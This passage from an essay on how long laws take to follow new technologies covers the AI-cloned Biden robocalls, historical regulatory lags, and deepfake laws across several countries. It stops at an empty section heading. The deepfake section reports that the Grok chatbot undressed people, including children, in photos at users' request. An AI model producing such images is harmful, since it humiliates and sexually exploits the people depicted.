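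*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that AI robocalls remain legal under the same restrictions as other calls with artificial or recorded voices, although many headlines said the FCC had made them illegal. The ruling made little difference to Kramer's position because the calls played a recording, which is "prerecorded" however someone produced it. The ruling mattered more for AI systems that generate speech during a live call, because it removed doubt about whether the restrictions covered them.

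The capability date is less certain than the others because voice cloning improved gradually. The table uses one candidate, November 2016, when Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a prototype that could make a recorded speaker appear to say new words. The table dates harm from the New Hampshire calls, although someone may have committed fraud with a cloned voice earlier.

| Event | Law | Since the calls (January 21, 2024) | Since November 2016 |
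|---|---|---|---|
| FCC releases its ruling on AI voices, February 8, 2024 | Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | 18 days | 7.3 years |
| FCC fines Kramer $6 million, September 26, 2024 | Truth in Caller ID Act (2009) | 249 days | 7.9 years |
| Jury acquits Kramer, June 13, 2025 | New Hampshire criminal law | 509 days | 8.6 years |
| Federal court orders Kramer to pay three voters, November 21, 2025 | Telephone Consumer Protection Act, Voting Rights Act (1965), state election law | 670 days | 9.0 years |

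If the objection holds, all these figures should be replaced by a lag of zero, because the 1991 Act was already about 25 years old when Adobe gave its demonstration.

The $6 million fine is poor evidence for either side because it punished Kramer for the false caller ID. The same recording would not have led to this fine if he had displayed an accurate number. The FCC treated the fake voice as further evidence that Kramer meant to cause harm, but a violation of the caller ID law does not depend on what the caller says. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not allege that Kramer had broken the 1991 Act, or that Lingo Telecom had, the phone company that agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million over the calls.

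The criminal case against Kramer ended in acquittal on every charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). New Hampshire had charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and he admitted arranging the calls. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports the defense's argument that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not approved. The defense also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Juries do not publish reasons, but none of these arguments depended on AI. The state had trouble with words like "candidate", and it would have had the same trouble if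 a human impressionist had recorded the message.

### Where an old law protects people

The civil case is the best support for the objection. The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the calls sued in March 2024. In October 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable under the 1991 Act for calls placed before the FCC's ruling, and its reasoning on that claim relied on the Act's original wording. The voters did not have to prove a loss, which might have been difficult because all three had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway. The Act sets damages of $500 per violation and the two state election laws add $1,000 each, for a total of $2,500, which the recommendation tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The final order in November gave each voter $7,500 and barred Kramer from repeating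 the conduct anywhere in the country.

Much of the 670 days also had nothing to do with AI, and an ordinary robocall case could have taken as long. Kramer apparently tried to avoid receiving the court papers, and the court turned down an early request for judgment because claims against three companies were still pending.

But the voters won by default because Kramer never appeared, and a defendant who doesn't appear concedes the facts in the complaint. Those facts would also have been unusually easy to prove. Kramer had left a trail of emails and discussed the scheme in interviews, and investigators could trace the calls through Lingo and two related companies. The civil standard of proof is also lower than the criminal one. A caller who used foreign phone companies to avoid being traced and said nothing about the scheme would violate the same Act but would be far less likely to face a judgment.

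General laws may also fail to cover some of the people involved. The voters sued Kramer and three companies that had helped deliver the calls, but not the magician or Eleven Labs. This is a natural result of the 1991 Act, which places liability for telephone calls on whoever initiates them and, in some cases, on the person the caller acts for. The Act did not regulate voice cloning, and it would not have applied if Kramer had posted the recording on a website.

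Someone then has to enforce the judgment. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer refused to pay either the voters or the FCC. The FCC's position has since weakened. On June 4, 2026, in a case about fines against phone companies, the Supreme Court held that the FCC's penalty orders state only the agency's view and do not conclusively resolve a dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) concludes that the orders "do not obligate payment". To collect, the Justice Department would have to sue, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T*, the court would then hear the case afresh. Kramer was not a party to that decision, but its reasoning seems to also cover the $6 million fine.

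Private lawsuits make enforcement less dependent on officials, but not every law allows them. US courts disagree about whether anyone other than the Attorney General can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League relied on. The New Hampshire court assumed that private parties could, without deciding the question. If other courts decide that they can't, the Act's 1965 ban on intimidating voters will protect people from cloned voices only when the Attorney General chooses to act.

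The objection is therefore right about many cases in which people use a new tool to commit an old wrong. But the existence of a law does not prove that people are protected. The prosecution and the civil suit were brought against the same man over the same calls, and only one of them succeeded.

### Why lists of AI laws overstate the gap

Researchers who study AI governance often work from collections of documents about AI, because these are easy to search and count. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains a large one, the AGORA archive. It includes general laws that an authority has tailored to AI but typically leaves out those that merely happen to apply. It would therefore leave out the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 Act and the caller ID law, although most of the enforcement in New Hampshire relied on them. The earliest federal entry for the case would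 probably be the FCC's ruling of February 2024, so a researcher counting from 2016 would find more than seven years without a rule.

The distortion is probably largest in heavily regulated industries. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 federal documents from AGORA with the judgments of 272 experts, who gave finance and insurance the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of 24 AI risks. Only 20 percent of the documents that discuss fraud and scams mention the sector. But banks and insurers already operate under extensive rules that apply whether or not they use AI. Hung and colleagues say that low coverage in their data does not show that a sector lacks adequate regulation, and that existing rules may still miss risks specific to AI.

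Such collections can also mislead about speed. In the same data, several measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. The longest wait that Hung and colleagues mention, 664 days, was for a section of a flood forecasting law that set up research fellowships and named AI as a possible topic. That delay is very weak evidence of how long people wait for protection from a harmful use of AI.

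### Recording both dates

Adding every general law to the data would produce the opposite error, because nearly every harm would then have a lag of zero, including harms for which no victim has ever won a case. A better rule is to report, for each harm, both the date when a court or authority first successfully applied a general law to it and the enforcement date of the first specific law. "Successfully" should mean with a conviction, judgment or order that binds the defendant and concerns that harm. Where nobody has tried, the entry should read "untested". Failed attempts, such as the New Hampshire prosecution, should get a dated note.

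For cloned voices in robocalls without consent, the general-law date would be November 21, 2025, with a note that the defendant did not contest the case. Some analysts might prefer May 2025, when two of the companies agreed to a final decree in the same lawsuit (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Consent Judgment*, 2025). An agreed outcome is weaker evidence of how a court reads the law, because it shows what a defendant was willing to accept. The FCC's fine belongs in the record for false caller ID. The FCC's February 2024 ruling should have its own entry as the end of official uncertainty, since it confirmed an existing duty and imposed no penalty. The date for a specific federal rule stays blank until there is one. The FCC was developing rules on AI calls when Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and it has since shown signs of favoring looser regulation.

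Like any first action, the general-law date needs the date of the violation beside it.

The record should also have room for an end date, because an agency can withdraw protection that a general law gave. In September 2026 the FCC was taking comments on a petition from the Club for Growth, a political advocacy group, to allow political robocalls to cellphones without consent, including calls in AI-generated voices. The petition would limit callers to three calls in 30 days and give them 10 days to stop after a request. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the petition. Writing for the Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) objects that the limit would mean little because many campaigns and committees could each make their own calls.

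## How long rules took for earlier technologies

AI is too new to show how long rules usually take to follow a new capability, so people who want a baseline look to older inventions, most often the airplane. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the US enacted its first federal law regulating civil aviation about 22 years later, in May 1926. Britain, however, had a law on dangerous flying by 1911.

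The table covers seven technologies, two of them in two jurisdictions. Each finished interval ends on the enactment date, which is the easiest date to find for an old law.

| Technology and place | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Scientists publish a gene-splicing method, November 1973 | City ordinance, February 1977 | 3.3 years |
| Nuclear energy, US | First reactor runs, December 2, 1942 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1, 1946 | 3.7 years |
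| Self-driving cars, Nevada | Five vehicles finish a desert course, October 8, 2005 | AB 511, June 16, 2011 | 5.7 years |
| Airplanes, Britain | Wright brothers' flight, December 17, 1903 | Aerial Navigation Act, June 2, 1911 | 7.5 years |
| In vitro fertilization, Britain | First birth, July 25, 1978 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, November 1, 1990 | 12.3 years |
| Hacking, US | Telephone hacking, mid-1960s | First federal computer crime law, October 12, 1984 | about 19 years |
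| Airplanes, US | Wright brothers' flight, December 17, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 20, 1926 | 22.4 years |
| Nanotechnology, US | Experts already debating binding rules, about 2006 | None specific to nanotechnology by September 2021 | at least 15 years, unfinished |
| Self-driving cars, US | Five vehicles finish a desert course, October 8, 2005 | No federal standard for driving ability by December 2026 | over 21 years, unfinished |

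The dates for recombinant DNA, nuclear energy and in vitro fertilization are commonly cited. Several of the starting dates are open to dispute. Only a handful of people saw the Wrights' 1903 flight, and the brothers did not give public demonstrations until August 1908. Counting from then shortens the British lag to under three years and the American lag to just under 18. The first reactor was a military secret, so the public could not have asked for a law on it until the atomic bombs fell in August 1945, a year before the Act.

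Enforcement usually came later than the dates in the table. The FAA biography *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* reports that MacCracken, the first federal aviation regulator, issued the first regulations on December 31, 1926. Pilots, mechanics and aircraft owners then had until May 1, 1927 to apply for licenses or face a $500 fine.

The nanotechnology entry relies on Gary Marchant, who wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that people had insisted on binding rules 15 years earlier and that the United States still had none specific to the field. Whether it had none depends on what counts as a rule, because in 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency began requiring companies to report on certain nanoscale chemicals. That requirement is binding but does not restrict the materials.

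### Gwern's estimates

*Regulatory lags for New Technology* puts the lag at more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for hacking. For each technology, Gwern chose a date when it became feasible, looked for the first law or serious enforcement, and collected press reports and legal articles about the years between.

For hacking, the period starts in the mid-1960s with the discovery of "blue boxing", imitating the telephone network's control tones to make free calls. Gwern names two possible ends, the federal computer laws of the mid-1980s and Operation Sundevil, a Secret Service crackdown that became public in 1990. The period therefore lasted 20 to 25 years, so the figure of 30 looks too high.

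It also starts with one harm, stealing phone calls, and ends with a rule on another, breaking into computers. The first American rule came sooner than either of Gwern's endpoints. History of Information's *The Florida Computer Crimes Act, Probably the First U. S. Legislation* dates Florida's law to 1978, about 13 years after blue boxing began. Library Systems Newsletter's *States enact computer crime legislation* (1984) counted about 23 states with such laws by June 1984. Congress passed a federal law that October, according to EBSCO's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 (CFAA)*, and expanded it in 1986.

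General law had covered part of the problem before then. A manual from the US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section explains that prosecutors could use the mail and wire fraud statutes against some computer crimes but did not have every tool they needed. A legal review from the department's Office of Justice Programs argued that virtually every crime involving a computer already broke some other law. Florida's legislators acknowledged this overlap in their statute, which they called "supplemental and additional" (reproduced in Justia's *2010 Florida Code*, 2010). The 19-year figure therefore overstates how long many hacking victims waited for an enforceable rule.

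The estimated lag for self-driving cars is 5.7 years, measured from a 2005 race to a 2011 Nevada law. DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, a history by the Pentagon's research agency, records that no vehicle finished the desert course in March 2004 and that five finished a 132-mile course on October 8, 2005. Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011) shows that the governor approved the bill on June 16, 2011. The lag is 6.4 years if measured to March 1, 2012, when the section on autonomous vehicles took effect. Gwern considered even the later state laws highly preliminary, because they left open who pays after a crash.

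A more basic problem is that Nevada's law was meant to permit driverless cars. It told the state's motor vehicle department to write regulations "authorizing the operation of autonomous vehicles" (quoted in Calo 2011, *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*). Calo, a legal scholar at Stanford, knew of no law that had prohibited driverless cars, but the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Gwern also quotes, wrote at the time that they were illegal in all 50 states. If Cowen was right, the law ended a delay caused by regulation. Google had not waited for the legal question to be settled, and its cars had driven more than 100,000 miles on public roads before it announced the project in the fall of 2010.

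### Self-driving cars since 2011

When California's governor, Jerry Brown, signed a self-driving car law in September 2012, someone asked who would get the ticket if such a car ran a red light. Brown didn't know but guessed it would be the owner, and he predicted that this would be "the easiest thing to work out". The state's procedure for citing the manufacturer began almost 14 years later. The California DMV announced the rules on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). From July 1, police could issue a notice when a driverless car appeared to commit a traffic violation, and the manufacturer had 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

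The same rules let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The motor vehicle department can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. These rules revised a permit system that California already had, so driverless cars were regulated before July 2026. But the delay shows how long a specific, foreseeable gap can stay open after a legislature has nominally dealt with a technology.

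Federal standards for automated driving are unfinished. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, wants to define the driving skills an automated car must have and the tests to measure them. The regulatory agenda published by the White House budget office (OMB) lists this project at the "prerule" stage, with a first request for comments planned for October 2026. In September, the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA's head hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

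The term ends in January 2029. A standard adopted then would come about 23 years after the desert race, slightly longer than Americans waited for the Air Commerce Act. Counting from October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, the wait would be about eight years, a fairer measure of how long passengers and other road users would have gone without a standard.

NHTSA can still provide some protection with its older powers. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed. In September, NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, which the company had put on the road in Austin without going through the agency's exemption process (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). Some older standards also hold the technology back because they assume a human driver. NHTSA has proposed dropping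 the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive. The agency is therefore trying to end both a delay and a lag for the same vehicles.

### Why some rules came sooner

The most popular explanation for a fast rule is a single visible disaster, and Britain in 1911 is a good example. That spring, pilots flew over the crowds at the University Boat Race and at an airfield in Hendon. On May 21, at Issy-les-Moulineaux near Paris, an airplane crashed into spectators, killing the French war minister and injuring the prime minister. According to Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament's debates, the House of Lords took the Aerial Navigation Bill through all its stages in one afternoon, on June 1, and the bill received royal assent the next day, 12 days after the crash.

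But the police had raised the danger with the government before the crash, mainly because of the crowds expected at the coming coronation. Officials had also drafted a comprehensive bill in 1910, but Parliament had not found time for it. The Act passed after the crash was much narrower and let the Home Secretary ban flights over particular places. The government dropped a clause against reckless flying after the Royal Aero Club objected that it was vague and would hold back aviation, and cut the maximum prison sentence from two years to six months. Winston Churchill, then Home Secretary, had described the plan in the Commons as "a short interim Act" (Hansard for May 24), with fuller legislation to follow. In February 1919 members were still debating a clause on the general power to regulate flying.

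Rules can also follow without a disaster. No accident preceded the recombinant DNA ordinance in Cambridge, a city with two large research universities. It passed after biologists publicly questioned the safety of their own experiments. Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce (1988) concluded in *Process of Criminalization* that the media were crucial to the criminalization of hacking, because they supplied both the evidence that computer crime was common and a view of what to do about it. A disaster may matter mainly because it draws this kind of attention to a problem, which other events can also do.

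There is only weak evidence that rules come faster when a technology has few producers, although officials should find it easier to know whom to regulate. A few firms control high-frequency trading and driverless taxis, yet neither got rules quickly by most measures. Nuclear energy did, but the US government owned the whole enterprise. The 1946 Act mostly decided which part of the government would control it, and no private owner stood to lose a business. Gwern left nuclear weapons out of the estimates for a similar reason, and noted that they have never come under meaningful global control. State ownership probably explains the short lag for nuclear energy, so that case offers little guidance on technologies that companies develop and sell.

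An existing agency speeds up the later stages. The SEC could approve its trading halts soon after the flash crash partly because it already had authority over the exchanges. The Air Commerce Act had to create its regulator first, but the first regulations still came only 225 days after Coolidge signed it. Having an agency doesn't guarantee that it will start making rules, though, as NHTSA's record on driving ability shows.

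Industries sometimes ask for rules. According to the FAA, people with commercial interests in flying pushed for federal safety standards in the 1920s because they thought the business needed them. Google's lobbyist approached Nevada legislators about self-driving cars in January 2011, and the governor signed a bill five months later, after votes of 36 to 6 and 20 to 1. In both cases the law came fairly soon after the industry wanted it, and most of the lag was before then. Industry support also affects what a rule contains. Google wanted a law that recognized its cars as legitimate, and Nevada's law roughly did that.

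Organized opposition is the hardest explanation to assess, because it can lengthen either a lag or a delay. It best fits Britain's law on in vitro fertilization. An official committee recommended a licensing authority in 1984, but Parliament took another six years to pass the law, and during that time opponents of research on human embryos tried to ban it outright. Opposition doesn't explain the lag for hacking, because Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce found no organized opposition to computer crime laws, which still took more than a decade. Opponents of self-driving cars have mostly held up permission. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that a bill to allow their deployment in Washington, D.C. stalled in November 2026 over jobs and public safety. Amazon had earlier waited for permission too. *Regulation Lags Technology*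 (Future of Capitalism, 2015) quotes a newspaper report that the company had to test its delivery drones indoors while it lobbied for months for permission to fly them outside.

None of the six explanations covers all the cases. They explain more when each is matched to the stage it shortens. Agencies and willing industries shorten the time from a proposal to a working rule, which was often brief anyway. In most of the slow cases, the long delay came earlier, when few people used the technology or few officials thought about it. Disasters and press coverage can end that delay, but no one can plan when they happen.

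### How far to trust the list

The list is a poor basis for an average. People remember these technologies because they led to famous laws or arguments, and a technology that a minor agency dealt with in six months is unlikely to be included. The list also leaves out technologies that never got a rule because nobody thought they needed one. Statistical methods that account for technologies still awaiting a rule can't correct the bias from choosing examples from memory.

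The sample of seven technologies is also too small to show how much each of the six causes mattered, because they tend to occur together. Britain in 1911 had a disaster, a minister ready to act and a flying club that accepted the final text, so the 12 days could be due to any of them. The choice of country also mattered a great deal. The American lag for airplanes was three times the British one from the same starting date. Much of that difference arose because the British Act dealt with flights over crowds, while the American one licensed pilots and aircraft.

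AI can spread faster than most of these technologies. An airplane needs a factory and a trained pilot, whereas a company can release a model to millions of people in a day. The gap between capability date and spread date, which accounts for much of the 22 years in American aviation, may therefore be very short for AI, which makes lags counted from the capability date especially misleading as forecasts. Hacking and data protection, where the law also had to deal with software that anyone could copy, are closer to AI in this respect.

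A sounder baseline would start with a list of technologies compiled without regard to the laws on them, such as every new product category in a trade directory for a given year. Researchers could then look for the first enforceable rule on each technology, including those that turned out to need none.

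## Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Many deepfake laws deal with sexual images, and how long these laws took to follow the technology depends heavily on the starting date used. The first US state law took effect five days after one plausible starting date, while the European Union's ban on tools for making such images came nine years after another.

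### Three starting dates

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which the performers had the faces of well-known actresses. The news site Motherboard reported on them on December 11, 2017, a convenient start date. People had been pasting celebrities' heads onto nude photographs for years, and film studios could already replace a face in a moving picture. The new software let an amateur replace a face in a video on a home computer, given many pictures of the victim and hours of processing. The capability date and the harm date are the same because the first public demonstrations were themselves abuse.

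The DeepNude app made fake nudes much easier to produce. It needed only one photograph of a clothed woman and took about half a minute. Motherboard wrote about it on June 26, 2019, and the developer withdrew it the next day, but others copied it. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a successor that works from an ordinary portrait, requires only an email address and provides the first few images free. June 2019 is the best spread date, because from then on anyone with a photo online could become a victim.

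Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, writing for the technology blog Techdirt, recount that Grok put people, including children, into bikinis or stripped them in other ways. Musk joined in by asking it to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini. "Nudify" tools had existed for more than six years, but with Grok a user could make the request in a public reply, and the picture would appear beneath the victim's own post, where others could see it. The calculations below use January 1, 2026, as the start date, although the episode began some days earlier.

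Most people who ask how long the law took probably mean the lag from 2019. Counting from 2026 mostly measures how fast governments act during a scandal.

### Sharing, making, hosting and supplying

Up to four parties can be responsible for a sexual deepfake: the person who shares it, the person who makes it, the platform that hosts it and the company that supplies the tool. Legislators mostly dealt with them in that order.

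Virginia already had a law against sharing real nude images of someone in order to coerce, harass or intimidate them. In March 2019 the state added "falsely created" images to it, and the change took effect on July 1, 2019. That was 1.6 years after the Reddit videos and five days after the report on DeepNude. Legislators had passed the amendment before DeepNude appeared, so the five days don't measure how fast Virginia works. California followed on January 1, 2020 with a law that lets victims sue.

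In South Korea, producing or distributing sexual deepfakes became a crime on June 25, 2020, but prosecutors had to show that someone who only made one intended to distribute it. In August 2024, reports emerged that students were trading fake nudes of their classmates and teachers in chat groups. About a month later, the National Assembly removed the need to show intent to distribute and also made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The amended law took effect on October 16, 2024.

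In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent became an offense on January 31, 2024. In June 2025, Parliament passed a law against creating one or asking someone else to, but the government had not yet brought it into force when the Grok episode began, and did so on February 6, 2026. As with the American trading halts of 2010, the response was fast because most of the work had been done beforehand.

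China was early to regulate the companies that supply deepfake tools. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for media that AI has generated or altered, took effect on January 10, 2023, and cover deepfakes of every kind. They require companies whose software edits faces or voices to prompt users to get the consent of the person depicted.

The United States had no federal crime specific to sexual deepfakes until May 19, 2025, when President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, 7.4 years after the Reddit videos. The Act makes it a crime to publish a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable adult without consent, if the material is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes harm. The criminal ban took effect immediately. Platforms got a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to take down an image, and any identical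 copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

The lag was much shorter for sexual images of children, which were already illegal in the United States. According to Masnick and colleagues, police have arrested several people for producing such images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X itself. Most of the lag in this history therefore concerns images of adults.

### Enforcement in the United States and Britain

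The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duties. The FTC (2026) announced that it had begun enforcing them the day they took effect, and that its chairman had sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, the week before. The day after enforcement began, the agency warned 12 nudify websites that they were breaking the law, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). A violation can cost up to $53,088.

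A warning letter does not count as a first action because it imposes no penalty. The FTC does not appear to have penalized any platform under the Act by early December 2026. A law about removing images is also poorly suited to nudify sites. The FTC objected that the 12 sites gave victims no way to request removal, but a site could presumably add one and keep making fake nudes.

Criminal enforcement has gone further. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com in what prosecutors called the first seizure of web domains under the Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on CFake, depicting 14,000 people. Italian police had alerted US authorities to the site and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspected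 administrator in Nice on June 10. By then an Ohio man had pleaded guilty in what TechSpot called the first federal AI deepfake case, so the first conviction came no more than 13 months after Trump signed the Act.

In both kinds of case, prosecutors relied on the part of the Act that applied from the first day and did not need the platform duties. This suggests that a grace period matters less for a crime that individuals commit than for a duty that companies must build systems to meet.

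In November 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 for not having proper age checks. The site would have avoided that fine if it had kept children out, even if it had continued to make fake nude images of adults. Like the FCC's fine over the fake Biden calls, the penalty was for an offense other than making deepfakes.

### The EU's ban on nudification systems

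Before 2026, the EU dealt with sexual deepfakes mainly through its rules on privacy and on large platforms. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, told Euronews (2026) that people perceived "a lacuna in the law". The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to manage the risks on their services. The Act could apply to Grok because Grok operated inside X, and the European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Act may not cover a nudify app that runs independently of any platform.

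The Grok episode prompted the ban. In mid-January 2026, members of the European Parliament called for the EU to prohibit nudification tools under the AI Act. The Commission was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's summary of Politico's reporting, *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The Commission had already proposed amendments to the Act on November 19, 2025, mostly to simplify it and postpone some of its duties. Parliament added the ban to that bill instead of waiting for a new one. Its negotiators and the national governments reached a deal early on May 7, 2026, that gave companies until December 2 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

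The deal came 126 days after January 1, and the ban applies 209 days after the deal. The total of 335 days is fast for the EU, but counted from DeepNude, the ban took 7.4 years. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's negotiators, said the agreement proved that politics can move as quickly as technology. It shows this at least for cases where a suitable bill is already under negotiation.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers material showing the sexual abuse of children. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes two conditions, either of which means a provider has broken the ban. The first is that making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudify app. The second, which applies to general tools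 such as Grok, is that users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. A person or company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

The second condition does not depend on the provider's intent, so it leaves room for dispute about which safeguards are adequate. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but warned in its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), that legislators had to draft it so that it spared legitimate uses. The final text makes one such exception for edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as correcting the lighting in a nude photograph. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the rest and is accepting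 comments until January 8, 2027, so the final version will appear at least 37 days after the date by which companies had to comply.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes that it is whichever is lower, so a nudify company with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. The higher limit matters for companies the size of xAI or Google, but much less for the small operators who run many of the worst sites.

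On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still online. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found most of the biggest ones accessible in at least two EU countries. NewsIreland.EU (2026) reports in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* that the nine drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, and being online does not prove a violation. Mantzarlis cautions that nobody can verify the sites' safeguards, although the Green politicians who publicized the analysis said flatly that none of the tested sites had effective ones.

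The more serious problem is who will enforce the ban. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, but Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that Austria had still not named an authority. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* points out that people can also go directly to court. In a country with no authority, court action and the AI Office's limited powers are the only means of enforcement, so the ban's application and enforcement dates do not quite coincide everywhere in the EU.

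The Commission immediately used its older powers, asking Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta on December 2 how nudify apps reach people through their services and what the companies do to prevent it. Such a request can lead to a formal case under the Digital Services Act, but it is not a penalty.

An audit published in October suggests that much of the harm lies outside the ban. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on what the audit calls gateway sites, where a page with the person's name and portrait links to a nudify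 tool. Shultz and colleagues want the law to cover those sites too, along with the misuse of models that anyone can download. Although the EU has moved ahead on regulating tools, they point out that it sets no fixed deadline for removing an image, whereas the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours.

### Marking AI-generated content

A duty to mark AI-generated content addresses a different harm, the deception of people who see or hear a fake. China has required labels on deepfake audio and video since January 1, 2020, about two years after the Reddit videos. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, for systems new to the EU market and on December 2 for older ones. The Commission had proposed giving older systems until February 2027, but negotiators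 chose the earlier date. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

People who publish deepfakes must also label them visibly, although the rules make exceptions for clearly artistic or satirical works. The EU offers free icons for this, but publishers can use their own labels instead.

Marking does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes. A woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude of her suffers much the same humiliation even if the file is marked as AI-made, and a site that ignores the ban is unlikely to follow a marking rule. Counting a marking rule as the end of the lag for sexual deepfakes would make China look several years faster than it was. A mark is more useful against political deepfakes if nobody has removed it, because viewers may change their minds when they know the recording is fake.

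### Election deepfakes

In the United States, laws on election deepfakes came before any serious harm. Texas made it a crime, from September 1, 2019, to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. California restricted deceptive recordings of candidates from January 1, 2020. The robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice, perhaps the first well-documented attempt to mislead American voters with a deepfake, came in January 2024. Measured from those robocalls, the Texas law had a lag of about minus 4.4 years.

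But the Texas law covers only video, so it would not have applied to those calls even if Texans had received them. The legislators had guessed the wrong medium, which is an example of Collingridge's information problem.

A federal judge struck down two later laws in this area, both from California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. On September 17 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws. One let people sue over deceptive AI content about candidates and took effect immediately, and the other required large platforms to block or label such content. Kohls sued, and on October 2, 15 days after the signing, Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, the second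 because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

California legislators introduced both bills the winter before the parody appeared, so a study that recorded only enactment dates would wrongly suggest that the state responded to it in under two months. Such a study would also miss that, for most purposes, the bills left the state with nothing enforceable.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

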